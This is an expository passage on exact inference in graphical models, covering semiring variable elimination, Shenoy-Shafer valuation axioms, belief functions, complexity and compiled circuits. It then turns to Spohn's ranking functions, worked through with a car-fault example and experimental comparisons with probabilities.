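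Some questions involve two kinds of ⊕. After a failed start, the owner may want the most probable combination of faults, whatever the state of the lights. The program must then add over the lights before maximising over the faults. This gives 0.0980 for the best combination, an empty tank with a sound battery. Maximising first gives 0.0080 for dead lights and 0.0970 for working ones. Their sum, 0.1050, is not the probability of any combination of faults, because the two maxima come from different combinations. *Revisiting Algebra and Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Ravanbakhsh and Greiner, 2014) examines such mixtures in general. Even if ⊗ distributes over both kinds of ⊕, the program cannot freely swap the two kinds, so it may have to remove variables in an order that produces large tables.

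### Axioms for combining and marginalising

Shenoy and Shafer go a step further and drop the individual values. Their basic objects are *valuations*, each of which represents some knowledge about a set of variables. A table of numbers is one example. Two operations act on valuations. *Combination* joins a valuation on one set of variables with a valuation on another and gives a valuation on all the variables of both. *Marginalisation* reduces a valuation to a smaller set of variables. Apart from the trivial requirement that reducing a valuation to its own variables leaves it as it was, there are three axioms:

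- Combination is commutative and associative.
- Removing variables in stages gives the same result as removing them all at once, so the order does not matter.
- If G is a valuation on the variables g, and H a valuation on h, then reducing their combination to g gives the same result as first reducing H to the variables it shares with G and then combining.

The third axiom is the distributive law for whole valuations. In the car example, G could be the table for the battery and the lights, and H the table for the tank, the battery and the engine. Removing the tank and the engine then requires work only on H. Tables with entries from any commutative semiring satisfy all the axioms. The first axiom follows from the laws of ⊗, the second from the laws of ⊕, and the third from distributivity.

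From these axioms, Shenoy and Shafer derive a method that answers many questions at once. One arranges sets of variables in a tree so that, if two sets share a variable, every set on the path between them contains it too. For the car, two sets suffice: {B, L}, which holds the tables for the battery and the lights, and {B, F, S}, which holds those for the tank and the engine. Each set sends its neighbour a *message*, which is its own valuation reduced to the variables they share. With the engine and the lights observed, the messages are as follows:

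{B, F, S} to {B, L}: 0.99 for a flat battery, 0.108 for a sound one
{B, L} to {B, F, S}: 0.009 for a flat battery, 0.0099 for a sound one

The first message leads to 0.893 for the battery, as before. Multiplying the second into the table of {B, F, S} and summing over the battery gives 0.0018711 for an empty tank and 0.0081081 for a full one, so the probability of an empty tank is 0.188. In a larger tree, before a set sends a message to one neighbour, it combines its own valuation with the messages from all its other neighbours. Two messages along each link are then enough to find the marginal for every set.

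A set must leave out of its message whatever it received from the neighbour it is sending to, because otherwise that neighbour's evidence would be counted twice. Some programs do this by combining everything first, here 0.00891 and 0.00107 at {B, L}, and then dividing by the message received, 0.99 and 0.108, which gives back 0.009 and 0.0099. Kohlas (2017), in *Algebras of Information*, notes that methods of this kind need extra algebraic conditions, so division is a convenience here and the axioms do not include it. Counting evidence twice is harmless if combining a piece of knowledge with itself gives nothing new, as with min.

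### What the axioms leave out

These axioms are weaker than the conditions for a network. They contain no conditional values, no cancellation and no counterpart of BN5, Halpern's condition on division. Shenoy and Shafer call the emphasis on conditional probability in many earlier accounts of such calculations "misplaced". In their view, one needs only a factorisation, whose factors need not be conditional probabilities.

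Variable elimination computed the combined table's marginals correctly from the made-up possibilities for the car, but those possibilities break Halpern's condition R2 on products of table entries. In the combined table, a flat battery has possibility 0.2, and so does a flat battery with an empty tank. Under min-based conditioning, an empty tank given a flat battery therefore has possibility 1, whereas the tank's own table gives it 0.5. So the combined table does not describe a car whose tank and battery are independent.

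Division also matters for expressing results relative to the evidence. Ravanbakhsh and Greiner point out that marginals in (min, max) cannot be normalised by an inverse, since no value undoes max. Min-based possibility can still have conditioning, because BN5 requires only that some value give the right product in the cases that arise, not that every value have an inverse.

*Conditional Independence in Uncertainty Theories* (Shenoy, 2013) adds the missing third operation, *removal*, which takes knowledge out of a valuation, just as combination puts it in. For probability, removal amounts to division. The paper defines X and Y as independent given Z when the joint valuation factors into one valuation on X and Z and another on Y and Z, which is closer to noninteraction than to Halpern's independence. With the extra axioms for removal, this relation obeys the semi-graphoid rules. The paper also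 adds an identity for each valuation, which leaves the valuation unchanged when the two are combined. If a probability table contains zeros, its identity is not unique, because the identity's entries can vary wherever the table has a zero. Probabilities conditional on events of probability 0, discussed earlier, have the same freedom.

### Belief functions

Belief functions satisfy the axioms even though they have no ⊕ on values, which makes them a good test of how much the axioms cover. A belief function starts from a *mass function*, which distributes a total mass of 1 over non-empty sets of possible answers. Mass on a set represents evidence that the true answer is in that set, without favouring any part of it. The belief in an event A, Bel(A), is the total mass on the subsets of A. Putting all the mass on "A or B" gives Bel(A) = Bel(B) = 0 and Bel(A or B) = 1, the same pattern that ruled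 out a ⊕ for the electrical and fuel faults earlier.

Shenoy and Shafer avoid the problem by combining whole belief functions with *Dempster's rule*, which treats two bodies of evidence as independent. For each pair of sets, one from each body of evidence, the rule assigns the product of their masses to their intersection, adding the products when different pairs have the same intersection. It discards any mass on the empty set, which represents conflict, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. To marginalise a belief function, one keeps the masses but drops the unwanted variables from the answers in each set.

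For example, suppose that a failed start proves that the car has at least one of the two faults. As a belief function on the battery and the tank, this evidence puts mass 1 on a set of three combinations: both faults, only a flat battery, and only an empty tank. A voltmeter then gives evidence of strength 0.6 that the battery is sound. This puts mass 0.6 on "sound" and 0.4 on "sound or flat". Dempster's rule gives

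mass 0.6 on "sound battery and empty tank",
mass 0.4 on "at least one fault".

Reducing this to the tank leaves 0.6 on "empty" and 0.4 on "empty or full", so the belief in an empty tank is 0.6 and the belief in a full one is 0. Neither piece of evidence alone supported an empty tank. Reducing to the battery instead gives back the voltmeter's evidence unchanged, as the third axiom predicts. The engine evidence alone gives no information about the battery, because its three combinations include both a flat and a sound one.

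The example also shows that Dempster's rule cannot compute the combined belief in an event from the two separate beliefs in that event alone. Both belief functions gave an empty tank belief 0, and combining them gave it 0.6. If the engine had not been tried, its belief function would have put all its mass on the full set of combinations. Both functions would still have given an empty tank belief 0, but its combined belief would also have been 0. The rule still uses sums, products and distributivity, but it applies them to masses, which are assigned to sets of combinations.

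This makes valuations larger. A table for k yes-or-no variables has 2^k entries, whereas a mass function on the same variables can give mass to 2^(2^k) − 1 sets. That is 15 sets for two variables, 255 for three and 65,535 for four. Mass functions based on real evidence often give mass to only a few sets, but combining them repeatedly can increase that number.

Saffiotti and Umkehrer (2013), in *PULCINELLA*, apply the common axioms in a single program that handles probabilities, belief functions, true-or-false constraints and possibilities with max and min. The user draws the variables and relations once, then chooses a theory. To add a new theory, the user supplies a few functions, chiefly for combining and marginalising. Their first example is to guess whether a man called Francesco will wear a black, white or polka-dot suit. His washing machine is broken, which is evidence of strength 0.8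 against white. He has also said he dislikes plain colours, which is evidence of strength 0.9 against both black and white. With belief functions, the first piece of evidence alone gives "polka-dot" belief 0, because it does not distinguish polka-dot from black. Combining both pieces by Dempster's rule gives it belief 0.9. Saffiotti and Umkehrer use the rule without rescaling, which also satisfies the axioms, so even belief functions need no division until the end.

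When it uses probabilities, the program has the user enter a relation between variables as a joint distribution instead of a table of conditional probabilities. With no information, it assigns equal probability to every answer, whereas with belief functions it assigns all the mass to the full set of answers.

### Conditional belief functions in directed graphs

A Bayesian network, unlike a tree of valuations, consists of conditional tables, and these have a natural counterpart for belief functions. The rows of a probability table add up to 1, so removing a node from its own table leaves ones for all the states of its parents. Likewise, a conditional belief function for a node can be a belief function on the node and its parents that leaves no information about the parents when the node is removed. For example, if a flat battery is evidence of strength 0.9 for dead lights, one can put mass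 0.9 on "sound battery or dead lights" and 0.1 on the full set of combinations. Both sets include combinations with a flat battery and with a sound one, so the function alone gives no information about the battery. By the third axiom, combining it with any belief function for the battery leaves that function's beliefs about the battery unchanged. A directed graph with such functions at its nodes therefore defines a joint belief function, and the method of messages applies to it.

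The chain rule factors every joint probability distribution, but some joint belief functions do not split into a marginal and a conditional belief function. Suppose a witness says that the battery is flat and the lights are dead, and this evidence has strength 0.5. The joint function then has mass 0.5 on this combination and 0.5 on the full set. Its marginal for the battery has mass 0.5 on "flat" and 0.5 on "flat or sound". Apart from a scale factor, only one function gives back the joint function when combined with this marginal. It has mass 0.5 on "flat battery and dead lights", 1 on the full set and −0.5 on "flat battery". A mass cannot be negative, so this is not a belief function, and the evidence cannot be split into one table for the battery and another for the lights given the battery.

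*An Axiomatic Framework for Propagating Uncertainty in Directed Acyclic Networks*, by Cano, Delgado and Moral, gives axioms for directed graphs under which factorisations have the usual independence properties, as Shenoy's axioms do for valuations. According to *On (Anti)Conditional Independence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2017), both sets of axioms restrict the belief functions to which they apply. Some belief functions factorise on a tree of sets but have no equivalent factorisation under these restrictions, and the paper proposes a different notion of conditioning to cover more of them. *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2017) argues that many approaches do not generalise Bayesian networks as claimed. It also observes that Shenoy and Shafer saw no need to represent independence between variables. Their method of calculation does not require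 this, but it is needed to read independencies from the graph.

### The cost of exact inference

Variable elimination is fast on a chain because each removal involves only one neighbour. For other networks, we can draw an undirected graph in which a line joins two variables whenever they appear in the same table. Removing a variable produces a table over all its neighbours, so they become linked to one another. If every variable has K states, removing one with d neighbours takes about K^(d+1) operations, according to Peyrard and colleagues, and the new table has K^d entries.

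The order of removal can therefore greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose a battery has ten yes-or-no symptoms, each of which depends only on the battery. Removing the battery first gives a table over ten symptoms, with 1,024 entries. Removing the symptoms first never gives a table with more than two entries. The *width* of an order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when it is removed, and the *treewidth* of a graph is the smallest width that any order achieves. Chains and other trees have treewidth 1, and the car's graph has treewidth 2. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of variables for a fixed treewidth, but exponentially with the treewidth, so inference can be easy in a network with thousands of variables but infeasible in one with a hundred.

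Peyrard and colleagues give the example of a pest that spreads over a grid of crop fields. Whether a field has the pest depends on the state of that field and its neighbours at the previous time step. If one removes the variables one time step after another, these dependencies soon link all the fields in a step, so with a hundred fields the table could have 2^100 entries. Finding the best order of removal is itself hard, so programs use rules of thumb to find a good one, which also gives an upper bound on the treewidth. If the bound is too high, one can still send messages around the loops of the graph until they settle. Ravanbakhsh and Greiner describe the results as surprisingly good, although they are exact only in special cases, chiefly for trees.

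Ravanbakhsh and Greiner prove that inference is NP-hard in every commutative semiring, under a randomised reduction, so no choice of operations removes the difficulty altogether. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. The proof starts from a problem called *unique satisfiability*. We are given a logical formula made up of clauses, such as "p or not q or r", and promised that at most one assignment of true and false makes all the clauses true. The task is to decide whether such an assignment exists.

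1. Make each statement in the formula a yes-or-no variable.
2. For each clause, make a table with the entry 1 where the clause is true and 0 where it is false. These are the semiring's own 1 and 0.
3. The product of all the entries for an assignment is 1 if the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Otherwise some factor is 0, and so is the product.
4. Combine the products for all assignments with ⊕. If there is no satisfying assignment, the result is 0 ⊕ … ⊕ 0 = 0. If there is exactly one, the result is 1.

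The argument uses only the behaviour of 0 and 1, which is the same in every semiring. The promise that the formula has at most one solution is necessary because the semiring laws do not determine 1 ⊕ 1. In the semiring of true and false with "exclusive or" as ⊕, 1 ⊕ 1 is 0, so a formula with two solutions would look like one with none. The result involves randomised algorithms because it relies on an earlier theorem of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, who showed that a fast randomised algorithm for unique satisfiability would give fast randomised algorithms for all problems in NP. The conclusion is slightly weaker than ordinary NP-hardness, but it holds for all semirings.

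More exact results exist for particular operations. Deciding whether the best value with (max, min) or (max, ×) reaches a given threshold is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a solution can be checked quickly. The proof for (max, min) uses the same construction, with an entry below 1 for each false clause. It needs no promise, because max(1, 1) is still 1. The corresponding question for (+, ×) is complete for PP, a class that contains NP and concerns, roughly, whether more than half of all cases have some property. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, this question is at least as hard as any problem with a fixed number of alternating maximisations and minimisations. Finding the most probable combination of faults while adding over the lights belongs to a class that is, as far as anyone knows, harder still. Using sets of probability measures requires further computation.

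### Compiling a network into a circuit

A program that will answer many questions about one network can record the additions and multiplications of the elimination once, as a *circuit*, instead of repeating the elimination for each question. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes how variable elimination produces a circuit. Each state of each variable gets a switch, which is 1 if the state agrees with the evidence and 0 if it does not, and the program multiplies the switches in with the table entries. For the car, the outermost operation adds two products, one for a flat battery and one for a sound battery. Each product multiplies that state's switch, its probability, a sum for the lights, and a sum for the tank and the engine.

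Finding the probability of a flat battery given S and L takes two runs of the circuit. The first, with the switches for "engine starts" and "lights work" off, gives 0.0099792. The second, with the switch for a sound battery also off, gives 0.00891. Dividing the second result by the first gives 0.893. Each run takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, but the circuit can be exponentially large, so inference can still be hard after compiling. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (2026) explains, following a 2003 result of Darwiche, that networks of constant treewidth have circuits of polynomial size.

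Such a circuit is easy to use if it is *decomposable* and *smooth*. In a decomposable circuit, the factors of each product share no variables, as with the lights on one side and the tank and engine on the other. In a smooth circuit, the terms of each sum involve the same variables. Wang and colleagues prove that, in any commutative semiring, summing out any set of variables then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. This again follows from the distributive law. A sum over a product of parts without shared variables is the product of the separate sums, so the summation can move down to the inputs.

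Multiplying two circuits is harder. Wang and colleagues show that it can be done in time proportional to the product of the circuits' sizes if the products inside them split the variables in the same way. This is useful for systems that combine a neural network with logical rules, which may need the probability that the network's output satisfies a rule. That probability is the total weight of the worlds where the rule holds, like the 13 in Belle and De Raedt's example. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes the exact method, which multiplies a circuit for the rule by a circuit for the distribution. Because the exact circuits can become too large, the paper studies approximating them during construction, using only approximations through which a neural network can still learn.

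Peharz treats circuits as models in their own right. A program can learn them directly from data instead of deriving them from a network, and their design keeps exact inference fast. They can represent any distribution, but some distributions with a compact graphical model would need an exponentially large circuit. Peharz reports that circuits still often compete well with models that do not allow exact inference.

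## Ranking functions

Variable elimination also works with ranking functions, which use min in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication. They can represent the beliefs of the car's owner, who finds an empty tank a little surprising and a flat battery very surprising. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised ranking functions in the 1980s to describe everyday belief, in which a person simply takes something to be true, and how such beliefs should change.

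### A theory of plain belief

Plain belief is hard to express in terms of probability. If a person believes whatever has a probability above some threshold, such as 0.99, then in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, they believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one of them will win. Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, objects that anyone who believes U and believes V, but not "U and V", has not grasped the word "and". Equating belief with probability 1 avoids the paradox but makes every belief permanent, because ordinary conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. Allowing conditioning on events of probability 0 lets a person give up such a belief once, but Spohn argues that this does not settle how to revise beliefs a second or third time.

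A ranking function κ gives each event a rank, which is a degree of disbelief. Rank 0 means that the person does not disbelieve the event at all, and rank ∞ means that the person rules it out. The rules are:

- κ(W) = 0 and κ(∅) = ∞.
- κ(U ∪ V) = min(κ(U), κ(V)).
- κ(U | V) = κ(U ∩ V) − κ(V), if κ(V) is finite.

A person believes U when κ(¬U) is above 0. U having rank 0 is not enough, because ¬U can also have rank 0, and then the person has no opinion. U and ¬U cannot both have positive ranks, since their union is W, so nobody believes both. If a person believes U and believes V, then ¬U and ¬V both have positive ranks. By the rule for unions, "not both U and V" also has a positive rank, so the person believes "U and V". Spohn adds that the same argument works under a stricter standard, where belief requires κ(¬U) to be above some number z.

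In the lottery, someone who treats all tickets alike must give "this ticket wins" the same rank for every ticket. One ticket must win, so the minimum of these ranks is 0, and each of them is 0. This keeps the person's beliefs consistent but leaves them with no opinion about any ticket, so they cannot believe that a particular ticket will lose, however many tickets there are.

### Ranks as powers of a small number

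The rules resemble those of probability because one can read rank k as a probability of roughly ε^k, where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose that U and V are disjoint, with probabilities aε^j and bε^k, where a and b are ordinary positive numbers and j is at most k. Then

P(U ∪ V) = aε^j + bε^k = ε^j × (a + bε^(k−j)).

If j is below k, the second term in the brackets goes to zero as ε shrinks. If j equals k, the brackets contain a + b. In both cases the probability of the union is of order ε^j, so the rank of the union is the minimum of the two ranks. If V has probability bε^k and U given V has probability cε^m, then U and V together have probability bcε^(k+m), so the rank of V and the rank of U given V add. Conditioning divides probabilities and therefore subtracts ranks.

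Ranking functions have all the structure that Halpern requires, so a graph with small tables can represent them too. In such a network, called a *κ-network*, the rank of a world is the sum of its table entries, one for each node. The conditional tables can also express ignorance, which a table of probabilities cannot do directly. *Action Networks* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 2013) gives a table for an engine and its ignition key. If someone turns the key, "the engine does not run" has rank 2. If nobody turns it, "runs" and "does not run" both have rank 0, so the table leaves open whether the engine runs.

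Real probabilities are not infinitely small, so to convert a table one has to choose an actual number for ε. Darwiche and Goldszmidt (2013), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a study from 1994, give a probability p the rank k for which

ε^(k+1) < p ≤ ε^k,

and rank ∞ if p is 0. With ε = 0.1, probabilities above 0.1 get rank 0, those above 0.01 and up to 0.1 get rank 1, and those above 0.001 and up to 0.01 get rank 2. This amounts to taking the logarithm of p to the base ε and rounding down.

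### The car in ranks

With ε = 0.1, the car's tables become:

| Node | Parents' states | Rank of "yes" | Rank of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, battery flat | none | 2 | 0 |
| F, tank empty | none | 1 | 0 |
| S, engine does not start | at least one fault | 0 | 2 |
| S, engine does not start | no fault | 2 | 0 |
| L, lights dead | B | 0 | 1 |
| L, lights dead | ¬B | 2 | 0 |

The smallest entry in each row is 0, which replaces the requirement that the probabilities in a row add up to 1. The rank of each of the 16 worlds is the sum of the table entries that apply to it.

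| Faults | S, L | S, ¬L | ¬S, L | ¬S, ¬L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, F | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, ¬F | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| ¬B, F | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| ¬B, ¬F | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Only the world in which everything works has rank 0, so at first the owner believes that nothing is wrong. Then the engine fails to start. The smallest rank in the two columns with S is 1, so κ(S) = 1. Taking the minimum over the relevant entries and subtracting 1 gives

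κ(F | S) = 1 − 1 = 0 and κ(¬F | S) = 2 − 1 = 1,
κ(B | S) = 2 − 1 = 1 and κ(¬B | S) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The owner now believes that the tank is empty and that the battery is sound. When the lights also turn out to be dead, only the column headed "S, L" counts. Its smallest rank is 2, and subtracting it gives

κ(B | S, L) = 2 − 2 = 0 and κ(¬B | S, L) = 3 − 2 = 1,
κ(F | S, L) = 3 − 2 = 1 and κ(¬F | S, L) = 2 − 2 = 0.

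The owner now believes that the battery is flat and the tank is not empty. So explaining away still occurs with ranking functions, and the rank of an empty tank has returned to its original value of 1.

### Evidence that may be wrong

Conditioning on L gives "the lights work" an infinite rank, and no later evidence can bring it back. Spohn therefore adapts a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for probabilities, in which evidence for V arrives with a certain *firmness* x. The ranks given V and the ranks given ¬V stay as they were, but ¬V now has rank x:

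κ′(U) = min(κ(U | V), κ(U | ¬V) + x).

Suppose the owner has not tried the lights after the failed start. A passenger reports that they are dead, and the owner accepts this with firmness 1. "Battery sound" then gets the rank min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and "tank empty" also gets min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The owner blames the battery, as he would if the lights were certainly dead. Next, the owner looks and comes to believe, with firmness 1, that the lights are working. "Tank empty" returns to min(0, 1 + 1) = 0 and "tank full" to min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. Every rank is now what it was before the passenger spoke.

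Firmness describes a person's belief after the evidence, which depends partly on what they believed before. Before the report, the owner disbelieved "lights dead" to degree 1, so the report had to shift the balance between L and ¬L by 2 to reach firmness 1. Shenoy proposed measuring evidence by this shift instead. Shifts have the same result in any order, and an equal and opposite shift cancels any of them. Spohn considers both properties desirable.

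Ranking functions use numbers to make these repeated changes possible. The *belief revision theory* of Peter Gärdenfors and others only orders a person's beliefs by how reluctantly they would give them up. This order determines what the person should believe after one change but does not provide a new order for the next. Spohn contends that ranking theory is the only adequate way to solve this problem.

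### What the ranks lose

In the car example, the rank of each of the 16 worlds agrees with its exact probability, converted with ε = 0.1. The conclusions do not always agree:

| Event | Exact probability | Rank of that probability | Rank from the κ-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| B given S | 0.085 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬F given S | 0.153 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬B given S, L | 0.107 | 0 | 1 |
| F given S, L | 0.188 | 0 | 1 |

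After a failed start with dead lights, the tank can be empty with the battery either flat or sound. Given the evidence, these two cases have probabilities of 0.089 and 0.098, so each has rank 1. The probabilities add up to 0.188, which has rank 0, whereas the minimum of the two ranks is 1. If ε were infinitely small, doubling a probability would never change its rank, but with ε = 0.1 it can.

The κ-network therefore supports stronger opinions than the probabilities do. Someone who calculated the exact probabilities and then converted them to ranks would have no opinion about the tank after the failed start, or about the battery after seeing the dead lights. In both cases, the network supports a belief in the more probable fault.

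Converting a probability table to ranks can also lose information before any alternatives are combined. With ε = 0.1, two independent events of probability 0.2 each have rank 0. Adding their ranks gives their conjunction rank 0, but its probability is 0.04, which has rank 1.

A smaller ε does not necessarily help. With ε = 0.02, an empty tank gets rank 0 and a flat battery rank 1. After the failed start and the dead lights, three combinations of faults tie for the lowest rank: a flat battery, an empty tank, and both. As a result, the owner has no opinion about either fault, although the exact probability of a flat battery is 0.893. Darwiche and Goldszmidt point out that if all probabilities lie between 0.05 and 0.95, a small ε gives them all rank 0. A large ε preserves more distinctions but is further from the assumption that justifies min and +.

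### Two experiments on car faults

Darwiche and Goldszmidt tested how much this matters on a larger car network from Microsoft Research. It had six possible faults: the alternator, battery, fuel pump, fuel, spark plugs and starter. The engine would not start in any of the eight cases, which covered every combination of whether the fuel gauge read empty, whether the lights worked and whether the engine turned over. For each case, they ordered the faults by exact probability and by rank.

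With ε = 0.2, the two orders agreed in all eight cases, apart from ties between ranks. With ε = 0.02, the two leading faults changed places in three cases. In all three, the gauge read empty and lack of fuel was the most probable fault, but the ranks put the fuel pump first. In one of them, lack of fuel also fell behind the alternator and the battery. The orders changed because, with the smaller ε, four rows of the table for starting the engine gave rank 0 to both starting and not starting, so those rows no longer favored either outcome.

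The κ-network and the converted probabilities agreed less well on strength of belief. With ε = 0.02, the probabilities left open in all eight cases whether the fuel pump was faulty, while the κ-network implied that it was faulty in four of them. To explain such differences, Darwiche and Goldszmidt examined two simple structures.

In one chain of yes-or-no variables, each variable has the same state as the one before it with probability 0.8. If the first is true, the next is true with probability 0.8, the one after that with probability 0.68, and the eleventh with probability 0.503, so the first variable gives almost no information about the eleventh. With ranks and ε = 0.2, however, "false" has rank 1 for every later variable. Each additional link adds another place where the state could change, but the rank depends only on the minimum number of changes needed, which is still one.

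The other structure is a hidden cause with many possible symptoms. In their example, the cause has rank 5, a symptom has rank 1 without the cause, and the absence of a symptom has rank 1 with the cause. As someone observes more symptoms, the probability of a further one rises gradually. In ranks, the person expects the next symptom to be absent until the fifth observation, has no opinion at that point, and expects it to be present from the sixth observation on, always with firmness 1. (Their text puts the neutral point at six observations, but their formula gives five.)

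In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, also from 1994, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013) measured how often the ranks identify the true fault in another network for a car that will not start. They considered twelve faults, three of which were catch-all categories for unlisted causes. For each fault they took the most likely result of each of ten observations, such as the lights, the radio and the age of the battery. They then removed observations one at a time, most expensive first, but always kept the failed start. This gave 116 test cases with different amounts of evidence.

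To compare the methods, they converted the ranks back into scores. The ranking method scored 1/n if the true fault was among n faults tied for the lowest rank, and 0 otherwise. The exact method scored the probability it gave to the true fault. An initial trial with 72 cases and values of ε from 0.0001 to 0.2 gave the best results at 0.1 and 0.2, so they used 0.1 for the main comparison.

The two methods performed almost equally well. The average score of each rose from about 0.15 with one observation to about 0.47 with ten, while the number of faults tied for the lowest rank fell from 7 to 1.21. Neither did better, even with all ten observations, because the network could not distinguish some faults from one another.

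They then made the faults more common by multiplying their prior odds by factors of up to 1,000. The methods remained almost indistinguishable up to an average prior probability of about 0.03, but the ranks performed much worse at averages of 0.089 and 0.214. The drop coincides with some priors exceeding ε. At an average of 0.03, the most common fault had a prior of 0.091, so every fault was still surprising. At an average of 0.089, the most common fault had a prior of 0.231 and therefore had rank 0 before any evidence was observed.

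Henrion and colleagues conclude that ranks suit machines and perhaps areas of medicine where diseases have priors below 1%. They caution that they tested only one simple network with few loops. Each of their cases also consisted of the most likely observations for one fault, so the experiment does not show how ranks handle a fault with unusual symptoms. The rounding method also seems to matter. They gave a probability of exactly ε^k the rank k − 1 instead of k. With that rule, the failed start and the dead lights in the small car network above lead to no opinion about either fault, as with ε = 0.02.

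A later study suggests that the good results are partly due to the nature of diagnosis. Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, added random noise to the probabilities in three medical networks of 42 to 245 nodes. At the lowest level of noise, about a third of the odds they altered were off by a factor of ten or more, which is the width of one rank when ε = 0.1. The average probability of the correct diagnosis fell only modestly. One explanation is that with plenty of evidence this probability is often close to 0 or 1, where noise changes little. Another is that errors in both directions tend to cancel out when averaged over many cases, so the average is a weaker guide to how much an error matters for a single patient.

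### What the numbers mean

Giving an empty tank rank 1 and a flat battery rank 2, rather than 5, needs some justification. The standard way to justify a person's probabilities is to ask which bets they would accept. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, concedes that ranks "look arbitrary and seem to lack intuitive access", but argues that a person's ranks can be worked out from what they would still believe after giving up certain beliefs.

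*Contraction* means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. In ranking theory, contracting a belief in U lowers the rank of ¬U to 0 and leaves all ranks conditional on U and all ranks conditional on ¬U unchanged. A person can do this and report the resulting beliefs without mentioning any numbers.

Suppose that, before the engine fails, the owner gives up the belief that the car has neither fault. The rank of "at least one fault" then drops from 1 to 0. The rank of an empty tank also drops to 0, but that of a flat battery drops only from 2 to 1. The owner no longer believes that the tank is full but still believes that the battery is sound, which shows that a flat battery had the higher rank. A single contraction can show which of two ranks is higher, but not by how much.

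For this one needs several contractions in a row. Suppose the owner gives up the belief that the battery is sound, and then the belief that the tank is not empty. The ranks of the four combinations change as follows:

| Combination | At first | After giving up "battery sound" | After also giving up "tank not empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, F | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B, ¬F | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬B, F | 1 | 1 | 0 |
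| ¬B, ¬F | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No remaining belief links the two faults, such as "if the battery is flat, the tank is not empty", because the battery and the tank are independent. A flat battery raises the rank by the same amount whether or not the tank is empty (3 − 1 = 2 − 0). The lights, however, depend on the battery. An owner who gives up the belief that the battery is sound has no opinion about the lights, but still believes that they are dead if the battery is flat and work if it is sound. The beliefs that remain after a series of contractions therefore show whether two differences between ranks are equal and, if not, which is larger.

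Comparing differences between ranks is enough to construct a scale, just as laying equal lengths end to end is enough to construct a ruler. Spohn's survey gives an example with eight possibilities, which depend on whether Tweetie is a bird, is a penguin and can fly. Three of them share the lowest rank, 0. If the rank of "a penguin and a bird that cannot fly" is the unit, 1, then four equalities between differences give the remaining possibilities the ranks 2, 4, 8 and 11, one at a time.

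Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, prove that this works in general. They list laws that a person's repeated contractions must obey, and show that such contractions determine the ranks up to multiplication by a constant, so only the unit is left to choose, as with metres and feet. Multiplying all ranks by 2 is the same as replacing ε by its square root, so choosing an infinitely small ε is just choosing a unit.

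This answers the critic for a person's own beliefs, provided that the person's contractions satisfy the laws. It does not help an engineer who converts a table of probabilities into ranks, because rounding to whole numbers makes the choice of ε matter, as we saw in the example of the dead lights.

Spohn also resists treating ranks as a form of probability, although he agrees that they can formally be seen as logarithms of probabilities to an infinitely small base. On that reading, any belief would have a probability infinitely close to 1, and a person would have to be willing to bet their life on it. But people believe many things they would not bet their lives on. He prefers to study belief and probability side by side, as two theories with parallel laws.

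### Decisions, programs and causes

Ranks can be combined with utilities to give a rough counterpart of expected utility. In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, Pearl (2013) grades outcomes in powers of 1/ε, so that a very bad outcome has a utility of order −1/ε and a bearable one is of order 1. Suppose that getting wet without an umbrella is very bad, and that rain has rank 0 on a cloudy day and rank 1 on a clear day. Going out without an umbrella then has an expected utility of order −1/ε if it is cloudy. On a clear day the expected loss from rain is only about ε × 1/ε = 1, which is bearable. So one ought to take an umbrella if it is cloudy. When a disaster and a great success are both unsurprising, the ranks don't determine which outweighs the other, and Pearl's formula gives the result "ambiguous".

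*Action Networks* uses ranks for planning. If a driver turns the key and the engine does not run, the driver should expect the next attempt to fail too. A simple network over time does not predict this, because in that network the engine is just as likely to run on each new turn of the key. Darwiche and Goldszmidt therefore add a hidden variable for whatever might stop the key from working, such as a banana in the exhaust pipe. An obstacle of strength s has rank s, and obstacles tend to persist. Engine failure has rank 2 in their table, so after the first failed attempt the least surprising explanation is an obstacle of strength 2. That obstacle is probably still there on the next attempt, so the engine will probably fail again.

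*RankPL* (Rienstra 2017) presents a programming language based on ranks. The programmer can write a choice between a normal instruction and one that is surprising to a given degree, and can state what someone has observed. The program then returns a ranking of the possible results. One example diagnoses a circuit that counts how many of its three inputs are on. The circuit has five components, and the failure of each has rank 1. Only the third input is on, but the output reads two. Given this observation, the program finds exactly one explanation of rank 0, the failure of a single component. All other explanations involve more than one failure. An implementation can explore the least surprising possibilities first and stop once it has the answer, so it often doesn't need to compute the other ranks.

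Some theories of causation rank worlds by how normal they are, with lower ranks for more normal worlds. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* shows how large a bare list of such judgements would be. Five yes-or-no variables, such as stress, aspirin, a head injury, constricted blood vessels and a headache, give 32 worlds, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways even without ties. Besides using a network, the paper suggests shortening the list by deriving much of what is normal from the causal rules. If head injuries cause headaches, for example, a world with an injury and no headache is less normal than one with both. One then needs to record only the exceptions.

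## Possibility measures

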